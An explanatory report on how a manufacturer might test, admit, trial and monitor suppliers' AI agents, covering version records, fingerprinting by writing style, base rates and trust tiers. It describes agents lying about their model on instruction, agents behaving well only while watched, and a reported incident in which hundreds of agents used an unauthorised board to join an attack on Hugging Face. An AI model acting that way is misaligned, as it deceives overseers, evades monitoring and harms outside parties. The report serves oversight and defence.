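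Hashes can reveal changes to an agent's files. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string, and with a modern hash nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same one. When the manufacturer tests the agent, the supplier can hand over hashes of its instructions, tool list and software. The supplier combines these hashes with the model's name, its version and a date in a version record, then signs the record with a private key. The manufacturer can use the matching public key to check that the supplier issued the record and that nobody has altered it.

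If the supplier adds the line about $95, the hash of the instructions changes. But the manufacturer will notice only if the supplier computes the hash from the files it is actually running, and a signature can't confirm this because it proves only who made the record. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which would partly solve this problem. But a supplier that rents its model from another company has no model file to hash and must rely on that company's version name. The agent's memory is also a problem, because its hash would change after every conversation.

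The manufacturer can also check whether the agent's writing matches its declared model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the models behind agents that attack computer systems. They built decoy services that asked each agent for the name of its model and for short texts such as a risk assessment. A program then counted short sequences of characters in the texts and looked for the closest match among 15 known models.

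On the two services that collected both names and writing, the combination identified the right model in 90–92% of runs, with most of that accuracy coming from the names. Writing alone identified the right model in 36–54% of runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In a smaller test with agents running on six models, writing alone identified the right model 81% of the time. When the researchers told these agents to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and writing still identified the right model 77% of the time.

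Other researchers report higher accuracy on easier problems. Pasquini and colleagues cite Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), who named the right model family in 98% of sessions but had only seven models to choose from and used a single scenario.

These figures are too low to justify cutting an agent off automatically. At 77% accuracy, a check of 20 agents that had not changed would misidentify four or five of them. Accuracy also varied widely between models. Across the main runs, writing alone identified Grok-4.6 81% of the time and GLM-5.3 only 21%. The manufacturer has an easier task, because it only needs to check whether the writing fits the model the supplier declared. A mismatch would be a reason to ask the supplier about it and repeat the test.

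Pasquini and colleagues could also recognise the software around the model. In a separate test with four agent frameworks, they identified the right one in 92% of runs, using signs such as how long the framework waited for a slow reply.

Recognising a model by its writing doesn't measure its character. In the test with false names, one added instruction made agents that normally gave their true name lie about it in 92% of runs, yet their writing stayed almost as recognisable as before. A writing check that instructions don't affect can help spot a swapped model, but for the same reason it can't reveal that the supplier has told the agent to lie.

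### Retesting, observation and comparison

Changes that the supplier declares are the easiest to handle. The manufacturer can ask for a signed record at each connection and repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Results could also expire after a set period if nothing changes. The writing check might catch an undeclared change of model, but probably not an undeclared edit to the instructions. Retesting is expensive if the supplier edits its instructions every day. A shorter test for minor edits would save money, but as the line about $95 shows, it is hard to tell which edits are minor.

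Retesting an agent when its version record changes does little about drift, because the agent can drift while the record stays the same. The supplier could start every negotiation from the state the manufacturer tested, with the agent's memory cleared. The agent would then lose useful notes about earlier orders, and it could still drift within a long negotiation. Alternatively, the manufacturer could test a duplicate of the running agent after some weeks of work, so that the test doesn't enter the original's memory. The manufacturer would need the supplier's help to do this.

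Unannounced observation makes an agent less likely to recognize that it is being tested. The manufacturer can tell suppliers that it reviews some negotiations without saying which, then have people or LLM judges rate a random sample. The agent may still suspect a test, but OpenAI's models suspected one far less often in real use than in tests. Observation starts only after the agent is inside, when a lie may already have cost the manufacturer money, so it suits staged agents best.

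Outside a test, the manufacturer also doesn't know the supplier's true costs, so it would have to focus on claims it can verify, such as whether parts are in stock. Monitoring agents may become less effective too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

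The manufacturer can compare its tests with real negotiations to see how far to trust them. It might count false claims about stock in both, since it sets the stock level in the test and can check deliveries in real orders. In the invented example with lying rates of 2% and 9%, 100 test negotiations and 100 real ones would produce about 2 lies in one set and 9 in the other. Chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, and measuring rarer behaviour would take far more data than one supplier provides.

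A gap would also not prove that the agent recognised the test, because real orders differ from test orders in other ways. More realistic tests would narrow those differences, but OpenAI warns that a setting which seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae reports that even a replay of real conversations can be recognisable as a test if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent. If the gap stays large, the manufacturer should base its decisions about an admitted agent on the live record, and use the tests mainly to compare applicants that don't have one yet.

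## From one agent's tendencies to the behaviour of a group

Suppose the manufacturer tests ten suppliers' agents one at a time, all ten pass, and it connects them to a shared channel. The tests show how each agent behaves alone, but the manufacturer needs to know how they will behave together. If nine pass and one fails, it may also want to know whether that one would disrupt the others on the channel. The games with hundreds of strategies are one reason to doubt that individual results can predict this, because the same mix of strategies did well in groups of four and badly in groups of 64.

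### Agreeable agents and the agents that exploit them

Traits affect how agents treat one another, at least when an instruction sets the trait. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against simple programs. Each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

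The researchers changed one Big Five trait at a time in the models' instructions, and agreeableness had the largest effect in all three models. With agreeableness at its minimum, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. This condition partly tested obedience, because its instructions described the agent as highly competitive and strongly focused on its own interests, which is close to telling it to defect.

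At maximum agreeableness, GPT-4o cooperated more with a program that always defected and with one that played at random, and its average payoff was lower than under any other trait setting. GPT-5 also cooperated more, but it conceded less to these two opponents than GPT-4o did.

In a group, how much an agent gains or loses by defecting depends on how its partners play. Over ten rounds, two agents that always cooperate earn 30 points each. An agent that always defects earns 50 against a partner that always cooperates. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, the same defector earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Its total is 14, less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating.

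A gate that admits only the most agreeable agents could therefore let a selfish agent that gets through gain more from the group. The manufacturer should prefer agents that cooperate with cooperators and stop when someone exploits them, but a single agreeableness score doesn't measure this. Ong and colleagues found that their agreeable model lied less but was easier to exploit. Their separate rates for exploitability, forgiveness and retaliation are more suitable measures.

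### Assigned and measured traits

Most studies of traits in groups assign the trait through an instruction, but a gatekeeper has to measure the trait an agent already has. Assigned and existing traits can give different results.

Sakai and colleagues both assigned personality scores to models and measured them with a questionnaire. Agreeableness mattered most among the assigned scores, but when the researchers gave the three models a 44-item questionnaire before the games, their agreeableness scores were almost the same, at 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 out of 5. The models still played differently. GPT-3.5 cooperated fairly often even with opponents that defected, while GPT-5 often defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate.

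The researchers then put each model's own scores into its instructions and repeated the games. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o cooperated more with the defecting and random programs and earned less, and GPT-5 almost stopped defecting against cooperative opponents. These changes suggest that the scores had not already described how the models play, but part of the change may have come from the instructions, which also told the models to act in keeping with their profile.

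An assigned persona doesn't fully determine behaviour either. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave the same 20 personas to four small models in a similar game. Two cooperated in most sessions, while the other two varied their strategy much more.

Studies that assign traits to agents therefore show what might happen if a supplier wrote certain instructions, but not whether an agent that scores high on the manufacturer's test would behave the same way.

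### The same traits in different groups

Even when traits predict which agents cooperate most, they may not predict how much the group cooperates. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simulated two-dimensional space, where they moved around and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with nearby copies. Each copy received random Big Five scores centred on the human average.

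When the agents remembered one past encounter with each partner, assigned agreeableness correlated at 0.55 with how often an agent cooperated. That is strong for this field and corresponds to about 30% of the variation in cooperation between agents. The researchers also varied how many encounters the agents could remember, and reran the simulation without assigned traits.

| Encounters remembered per partner | Cooperation with assigned traits | Cooperation without assigned traits |
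|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

The four groups with assigned traits drew their scores from the same distribution, so a gatekeeper looking only at scores would have rated them about the same. But one group cooperated 90% of the time and another 8%. An operator that gave its agent a longer memory could change the group's behaviour without changing any agent's personality score.

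Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few agents prone to defect, such as those low in agreeableness, create distrust that persists when agents have a longer memory. This would help explain why cooperation fell further among agents with assigned traits, but it can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also fell without them. The simulation flipped about 3% of choices at random, so even cooperative agents had some defections to remember. The agents also wrote about the past more negatively as their memory grew, and this was already visible in the first 30 of 500 steps.

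These results come from one model, with only three runs per memory length in the groups without assigned traits. Other models might react differently to a longer memory. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put nine open-weight models in the same network game with the same payoffs, and the groups settled at very different levels of cooperation.

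Their study also shows that a healthy group average is weak evidence about any one member. Groups running on Llama 4 came closest to the human average, cooperating 29% of the time compared with 37% for people. But the agents differed from one another much less than people did, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17.

### Disagreeable teams

The effect of a trait also depends on the task. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, gave whole teams the same personality and measured their work on three kinds of task:

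- Coding: three agents write a small game together.
- Research: five agents discuss a topic and develop a research idea.
- Bargaining: a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a consumer product.

For coding and research, an LLM judge counted how many milestones the team reached. For bargaining, the researchers counted how often the two sides agreed on a price. The low-agreeableness instruction described each agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. A milder version described the agent as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus.

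| Task | Model | Default | Low agreeableness | Milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, milestones | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| | Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Research, milestones | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| | Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
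| Bargaining, agreement | Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% |
| | GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |

Some default figures differ elsewhere in the paper, which also gives 40% for Claude's bargaining and 10.7 for DeepSeek's coding.

Low agreeableness clearly hurt research in three of the four models and nearly eliminated agreements in bargaining. In coding, only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the form of the product, because code has to follow strict rules however rudely the agents talk, while a research idea depends on agents building on one another's proposals.

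That explanation is plausible, but the coding result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also reached fewer milestones, and with only five coding tasks the study could easily have missed a real loss. The judge rated the default teams' code quality between 1.0 and 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it had little room to fall.

Bargaining is closest to the manufacturer's situation. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents still negotiated, moving away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% by default, but they accepted a deal in only 1%. Both sides had the same personality, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a disagreeable seller meets an ordinary buyer.

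The milder wording removed most of the damage to GPT-4o's research but little of the damage to Grok-3's or DeepSeek's. Some of the original effect may therefore be a reaction to hostile words. The two instructions may also describe different tendencies, since a candid sceptic isn't necessarily selfish. A gatekeeper that treated both as "low agreeableness" would group agents that affect a team quite differently.

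Instructing agents to be more agreeable than usual mattered mainly in bargaining, where agreement rose from 37% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 60% for Claude. A higher agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean better deals, because an agent can reach agreement by giving too much away. In coding, the instruction had no significant effect on milestones. The default agents were already agreeable, and acknowledgements of a teammate's contribution made up 56% of GPT-4o's counted communication acts before the instruction and 58% after it.

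### One disagreeable member

So much agreement could make a team settle on an idea too early, and a dissenter might prevent this. Keluskar and colleagues ran a pilot in which one disagreeable agent joined an otherwise ordinary team in the first, second or third position. The pilot's results are measured in milestones.

| Model and task | Ordinary team | Disagreeable agent first | Second | Third | All disagreeable |
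|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o, research | 10.5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3, coding | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.0 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 12.1 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The researchers conclude that a disagreeable agent works best as a critic in the lead position. It did the least harm there in four of the six rows, but none of the 18 teams with a dissenter beat the ordinary team. The pilot therefore found no sign that dissent improved the work, although it measured milestones and did not directly check whether teams had settled too early.

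One disagreeable agent can do a lot of damage. In a research team of GPT-4o agents, a disagreeable agent in the second position cut the milestones by 60%, almost as much as making every agent disagreeable. In five of the 18 cases, one disagreeable agent did more damage than a whole disagreeable team, though some of that is probably noise. Keluskar and colleagues also cite two reviews of studies of human teams, which found that the agreeableness of a team's least agreeable member predicts how well the team performs.

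An agent's place in the network may matter as much as its place in a speaking order. *NetworkGames* (2025) describes a simulation of 300 agents in which a few had far more contacts than the rest. When agents with a rational, self-interested personality held those positions, they became centres of defection. Some cooperative clusters survived at the edges of the network, which defection took longer to reach.

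A low score is therefore better grounds for limiting an agent's contacts than for assuming it will ruin any group it joins. For example, a supplier's agent can do less harm to the other suppliers if it exchanges offers only with the manufacturer than if it posts to a channel they all read.

### What a solo test leaves out

Testing agents alone can also miss behaviour that emerges only around other agents. El Kandoussi counted five behaviours in group chats. They were far rarer when the same agents worked alone, and four of them, including agreeing and taking the lead, never appeared.

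An agent can therefore score zero in a solo test because it had no opportunity to show the behaviour. If the manufacturer tests the supplier's agent alone and never sees it follow another seller's price increase, the manufacturer has learned almost nothing about whether the agent would follow one.

The make-up of the group also affected behaviour. Copies of one Llama model behaved more alike than the seven different models did, with average similarities of 0.85 and 0.56. El Kandoussi also included an agent that always failed, to see how the others would react. In 6 of 21 ordinary runs, some of the other agents mentioned its absence, took over its work or reassigned its tasks. The manufacturer would see reactions like these only by testing the supplier's agent in a group like the one it will join.

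Solo tests are still useful. If the agent lies about its costs when alone with one buyer, the manufacturer already has a reason to worry. But good behaviour in solo tests isn't enough to show that the agent will behave well in a setting with ten others.

### Predicting the group from one agent

There is a strong reply to this pessimism, which is that one agent can predict a group if the test includes what the agent will see there. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, showed this for the spread of social media posts. They told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post and asked whether it would share it too. By asking 200 times in each situation, they estimated

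f(m, k) = the chance that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it

How often the agent shared a post could differ widely even when the same proportion of its contacts had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had done so, it shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A test that recorded only the proportion would not distinguish the two situations.

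To predict the group, the researchers also had to allow for repeated exposure, because an agent that declines decides again when another contact shares. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing after one contact shares, 20% after a second does and 30% after a third. The chance that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, even though it was unlikely to share at any single decision.

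The last step works out where the process stops. In simplified form, the equation is

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) × A(q)

Here ρ₀ is the share of agents that post at the start, q is the chance that a given contact ends up sharing, and A(q) is the chance that an agent joins in when each of its contacts has shared with probability q. The researchers calculate A from F and the number of contacts the agents have. They start with q at 0, calculate the right-hand side, use the result as the new q, and repeat until q stops changing.

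A small change at the start can greatly change the result. In a hypothetical group, say an agent's chance of joining, A, is 0 when the share of agents already taking part, q, is below 0.2, and 0.9 when q is higher. If 15% of agents start, nobody else joins and q stays at 0.15. If 25% start, q rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.93. The agents are the same in both cases, so their scores on a solo test would be the same too.

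Baumann and Starnini compared their predictions with full simulations of 1,000 agents on three kinds of network. The predictions closely matched how far the posts spread and how many starters it took to tip a network, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. Predictions based on an average response that ignored the number of contacts were less accurate. On the network where a few agents had very many contacts, they were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points for the share of agents reached.

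The average could also hide a risk. On a sparse network, a post about gun rights spread from 1.6% to about 73% of agents. An agent with three contacts had an 82% chance of sharing it after only one of them did. The averaged response gave a chance of 45% and did not predict the large cascade. Testing in one big group did not solve the problem either, because most agents in the network had only a few contacts.

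This worked partly because all the agents ran on one small model, had no memory, and saw only the post and the two numbers, so f(m, k) captured everything that affected their decisions. Real agents remember earlier encounters and can change through long interaction. Memory greatly affected cooperation among the Gemini agents. Suppliers' agents may also run on different models and have different instructions, so each would need its own measurements.

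The manufacturer could still use the idea on a small scale. If ten suppliers' agents share a channel, each sees nine others. The manufacturer could measure how often an agent raises its price for each number of others, from zero to nine, that have raised theirs. At 200 trials for each of these ten situations, each agent would need 2,000 trials. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post because their agents had up to 155 contacts. A solo test covers only the situation where no other agent has raised its price.

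The manufacturer could then run a trial with all ten agents to see whether prices move as predicted. If they don't, the test is missing something the agents respond to, such as memory or who raised a price first. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such details step by step until the predictions match. They also suggest auditing the best-connected agents first, because their responses influence the outcome most when some agents have many more connections than others.

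### Many copies of one model

Testing in context may be even more important when the agents are copies of one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

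About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also names an internal research prototype as the main driver. A trait score for the internal model might have been a reason to exclude all its copies. But if fresh copies had been tested, those that later joined the attack would probably have scored nearly the same as those that didn't.

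This is an inference, because Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model to test its traits. The copies also differed in their tasks and in how long they could run, and these differences may have affected which of them took part. But the timing suggests that the situation mattered a great deal. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined it. To find out whether a copy would join, a tester would have needed to show it a board where hundreds of others had already joined.

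## Turning a score into admission, a trial stage or refusal

Even a test that predicts behaviour well can lead to bad decisions when few applicants are harmful. To act on a score, a gatekeeper also needs to know roughly how common harmful agents are and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Base rates

Suppose 1,000 agents apply to join the manufacturer's system over several years, and 20 of them would do serious harm, for instance by lying about stock the manufacturer depends on. The base rate, which is the share of harmful agents among all candidates before any test, is then 2%. The manufacturer's test flags 80% of the harmful agents (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

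| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% |
| Cleared | 4 | 882 | 886 | 0.45% |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

About six in seven of the flagged agents are harmless. The test makes few mistakes about any one harmless agent, but there are so many of them that the mistakes outnumber the correct flags. With a base rate of b, the share of flagged agents that are harmful is

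b × sensitivity / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

If a developer ran the same test on equal numbers of harmful and harmless agents, 89% of the flagged agents would be harmful. A supplier or test vendor could quote that figure honestly, but it would badly mislead a manufacturer if only 2% of the agents it tests are harmful.

Researchers often test detectors on mixtures of normal and anomalous sessions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of programs that check an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken it over. In the mixed test sets, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

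The researchers then calculated how their own detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions were attacks. One would score a hijacked session higher than an ordinary one about 88% of the time, but only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or 12.2 false alarms for every correct alert. The share of correct alerts ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the ordinary sessions looked like attacks.

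A hijacked agent is a different problem from an agent with a bad disposition, but in both cases a test's precision depends on how common the problem is. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tested LLM judges on hidden manipulation, reports that GPT-4.1's flags were mostly reliable only when manipulation was common, and that their precision collapsed when it appeared in 5% of cases.

A test's sensitivity and specificity can also change between settings. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of agent records did better than chance on a second collection. The manufacturer should therefore check a test on agents like those applying for admission.

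The base rate is usually a guess. If the manufacturer has worked with 50 suppliers' agents and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### What a correlation is worth

Studies of personality tests mostly report correlations, which say little on their own about how many bad agents a gate would stop. They can be converted if scores and behaviour are jointly normal, which roughly means that both follow a bell curve and have a straight-line relationship. If the manufacturer admits the half of the applicants with the better scores, the chance that an admitted agent is also in the better half by behaviour is

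1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A similar calculation gives the number of harmful agents that a test would flag, shown in the last column below. The calculation assumes that the 20 harmful agents are the worst-behaved 2% and that the manufacturer again flags 114 agents, this time those with the worst scores.

| Correlation | Admitted agents in the better half | Harmful agents flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
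| 0 | 50% | about 2 |
| 0.09 | 53% | about 3 |
| 0.40 | 63% | about 8 |
| 0.75 | 77% | about 16 |

Contreras found an average link of 0.09 between questionnaire scores and human ratings. Kocielnik and colleagues found a link of 0.40 for questions about one specific act, asked in the same conversation as the task. Using a questionnaire with a link of 0.09 to flag 114 applicants would catch about one more harmful agent than flagging 114 at random.

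The invented test in the first example, which catches 16, would need a correlation of about 0.75, far higher than most questionnaire results so far. The conversion is only rough for rare, extreme behaviour, because a harmful agent may differ from the others for a reason specific to it, such as a single line in its instructions.

### A three-way rule from costs

Once the manufacturer has an estimate of the probability p that an agent is harmful, it can compare the expected cost of each decision. Say that admitting a harmful agent costs 100 units and staging one costs 10, because a staged agent handles only small orders under watch. Staging any agent, good or bad, also takes 1 unit of staff time. Refusing a harmless agent costs 10 units in lost business. The expected costs are then:

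- Admit: 100p
- Stage: 1 + 10p
- Refuse: 10(1 − p)

Admitting the agent is cheaper than a trial stage when 100p is less than 1 + 10p, which means p is below 1/90, or about 1.1%. Refusing it is cheaper than a trial stage when 10 − 10p is less than 1 + 10p, which means p is above 45%. The manufacturer should put the agent through a trial stage when p is between these two values.

In the first example, each cleared agent has a 0.45% chance of being harmful, so the manufacturer should admit them. Each flagged agent has a 14% chance, so the manufacturer should put them through a trial stage. If a trial stage were impossible, the manufacturer should admit agents with less than a 9.1% chance of being harmful and refuse those with more. It would then refuse all 114 flagged agents, 98 of which are harmless.

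The total cost for the 1,000 applicants shows how much the middle option is worth.

| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 9,800 |
| Admit everyone | 2,000 |
| Admit the cleared agents, refuse the flagged ones | 1,380 |
| Stage everyone, without a test | 1,200 |
| Admit the cleared agents, stage the flagged ones | 674 |

With these losses, giving every agent a trial without testing leads to a smaller loss than using a fairly good test to refuse agents. Using the test to decide which agents get a trial does reduce the loss.

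The right decision also depends on the base rate, even when the test and the costs stay the same.

| Base rate | Risk if flagged | Decision | Risk if cleared | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | Stage | 0.11% | Admit |
| 2% | 14% | Stage | 0.45% | Admit |
| 10% | 47% | Refuse | 2.4% | Stage |
| 30% | 77% | Refuse | 8.7% | Stage |

A flag that justifies a trial at one company could therefore justify refusal at another that attracts more dishonest applicants.

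The thresholds also depend on the costs. If an admitted harmful agent cost 1,000 units instead of 100, the manufacturer should admit only agents with a risk below about 0.1%, and even the cleared agents in the first example would need a trial. If staging took more than about 8 units of staff time per agent, it would never be the cheapest choice.

A weak test may change no decisions. With a correlation of 0.09, the flagged agents would have a risk of about 2.8% and the cleared ones about 1.9%, so the manufacturer should put both groups through a trial stage, as it would without the test. The decision is the same at a correlation of 0.40 if the manufacturer flags only 114 agents. At that correlation, though, the manufacturer could set a stricter cut-off and admit only the better-scoring half, whose risk would be about 0.6%. At 0.09, even the better-scoring half would have a risk of 1.7%, which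 is too high to admit.

Some evidence suggests that thresholds work better when they are based on the losses from each kind of mistake than when they follow a standard rule. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models vote to approve or reject items in four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. On items held back for evaluation, setting the required number of approvals according to the losses from wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting an item reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Their rule has only two outcomes, approve and reject.

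### Fixed cut-offs

Most proposals set the thresholds without considering the consequences of a wrong decision. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) would approve an agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios, reject one that passes fewer than 80%, and require a person's approval for any agent in between. This rule has the same three-way form, but it would apply the same cut-offs to an agent that orders paper clips and one that orders brake parts.

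A pass rate also gives every failure the same weight. An agent that handles every routine request correctly and lies whenever a large order is at stake could score above 95% if few scenarios involve large orders.

Small test sets also make the cut-off unreliable. Tuan and Sanyal's pilot used sets of 30 scenarios, so an agent needs to pass at least 29 to reach 95%. An agent that fails 10% of the time in the long run would still reach that score in about 18% of attempts. The pilot compared ways of writing scenarios and did not test whether approved agents later behaved better. The best method covered 48.3% of a checklist of legal requirements, while their design calls for at least 95% coverage before anyone issues a certificate.

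Approval records have similar problems. One practitioner suggests giving an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its actions without changes, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that no measurement supports the figure. The paper recommends first deciding how large an increase in failures would be unacceptable, then collecting enough observations to detect an increase of that size.

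### Why repeating a test may add little

The manufacturer might try to reduce false alarms by testing the flagged agents again. If the second test's errors were independent of the first's, about 13 of the 20 harmful agents and about 10 of the 980 harmless ones would fail both tests. An agent that failed both would have a 57% chance of being harmful, which is high enough to refuse it under the three-way rule.

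But if the test flags an honest agent because it scores bluntness as hostility, it will probably flag that agent again. If every error repeated, the second test would add no information and the risk would stay at 14%.

Li and Hai measured how often errors repeat when language models act as judges. When the same model judged the same items several times with some randomness, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00. Taking the majority of three runs barely reduced the loss. Errors were less correlated between models from different families, but the average correlation was still about 0.6.

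Correlated errors limit how much even a very large panel can help. If every judge is right with probability a, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ)

as the panel grows. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the average into a probability. For judges that are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the result is about 14%. An unlimited number of such judges would therefore reduce the error rate only from 20% to 14%.

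These judges assessed facts and code, so the exact correlations may not hold for personality tests. Repeated runs still help measure how much an agent varies, but they can't correct a scenario or judge that measures the agent wrongly. The manufacturer would learn more from a second test with different weaknesses. For example, after an LLM judge flags an agent's negotiating style, the manufacturer could check the agent's claims about stock against deliveries.

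A manufacturer that retests supplier agents regularly and expels them after one failure would expel many harmless ones, whether or not the test's errors are independent. If a monthly test with 90% specificity made independent errors, a harmless agent would have a 72% chance of failing at least once in a year. If the errors repeated perfectly, the same 10% of harmless agents would fail every month.

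### How long a trial should last

The thresholds can also show when to end a trial. The flagged agents in the first example include 16 harmful and 98 harmless ones. Suppose that a harmful agent lies in a share q of its deals, that harmless agents never lie, and that the manufacturer catches every lie. After n deals without a lie, the odds that the agent is harmful are

(16/98) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The manufacturer can admit the agent once these odds fall below 1 to 89, which is the same as a probability of 1.1%.

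| Share of deals in which a harmful agent lies | Clean deals required | Time at ten deals a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | about 5 weeks |
| 1% | 267 | about 6 months |
| 0.1% | 2,675 | about 5 years |

A short trial can therefore reveal an agent that lies often, but not one that lies rarely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reaches a similar conclusion about rare, severe failures. If a trial can't plausibly gather enough observations, even a clean record can't justify giving the agent more freedom. The manufacturer would then have to limit the damage another way, such as by permanently requiring a person to approve large orders.

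The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way during the trial as afterwards. An agent that recognises the trial and behaves well only until it has full access would pass, which is a reason to keep reviewing a random sample of its deals after admission.

Several schemes make it harder for an agent to gain freedom than to lose it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. This is sensible given the losses in the example, where leaving a harmful agent in full membership adds 89 more units of loss than moving it back to a trial, while wrongly moving back a harmless one adds only 1.

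### The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for linking test scores to permissions. It sorts agents into tiers, each with a spending limit. Agents in the lowest tier can carry out small pre-approved tasks. Higher tiers allow them to accept contracts with verifiable goals, make their own contracts, create other agents and finally modify themselves.

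Three behavioural tests, each scored from 0 to 1, determine an agent's tier. They measure whether the agent keeps to its instructions when it has less context, whether it rejects invented facts, and how it responds to ethical dilemmas under pressure. A set of thresholds for each test turns the score into a tier, and the agent gets the lowest of its three tiers.

Baxi does not specify the thresholds. Suppose they are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for tiers 1, 2 and 3 on every test, and the supplier's agent scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65. Its scores qualify for tiers 3, 3 and 2, so it enters tier 2, the lowest of the three. Its average score of 0.80 would have put it in tier 3. Using the lowest tier stops an agent from offsetting weak conduct under pressure with skill at following instructions.

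Under the weakest-score rule, a single flawed test can also hold an agent back. In Baxi's test of ethical dilemmas, an agent scores above zero only if it changes its position or becomes clearly less confident during the dialogue. Part of the pressure to do so comes from fabricated institutional authority. An agent that was right to stand firm would score zero and drop to the bottom tier, whatever its other results.

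#### Decay and random audits

Scores lose value over time. After t days, the system multiplies each score by

e^(−λt)

where λ sets the speed. With λ = 0.01, the agent's lowest score falls from 0.65 to below 0.60 after eight days, so the agent drops to tier 1 unless it passes a new test. After 49 days the score is below 0.40 and the agent drops to tier 0.

This exponential decay is fastest at the start, although Baxi describes it as slow at first and faster later. The score loses 0.17 points in the first 30 days, 0.12 in the next 30 and 0.09 in the 30 after that. If the aim is to trust recent results and then withdraw trust quickly, a curve such as e^(−(λt)²) would fit better. With the same λ, it would remove about 9% of the original score in the first 30 days and 22% in the next 30.

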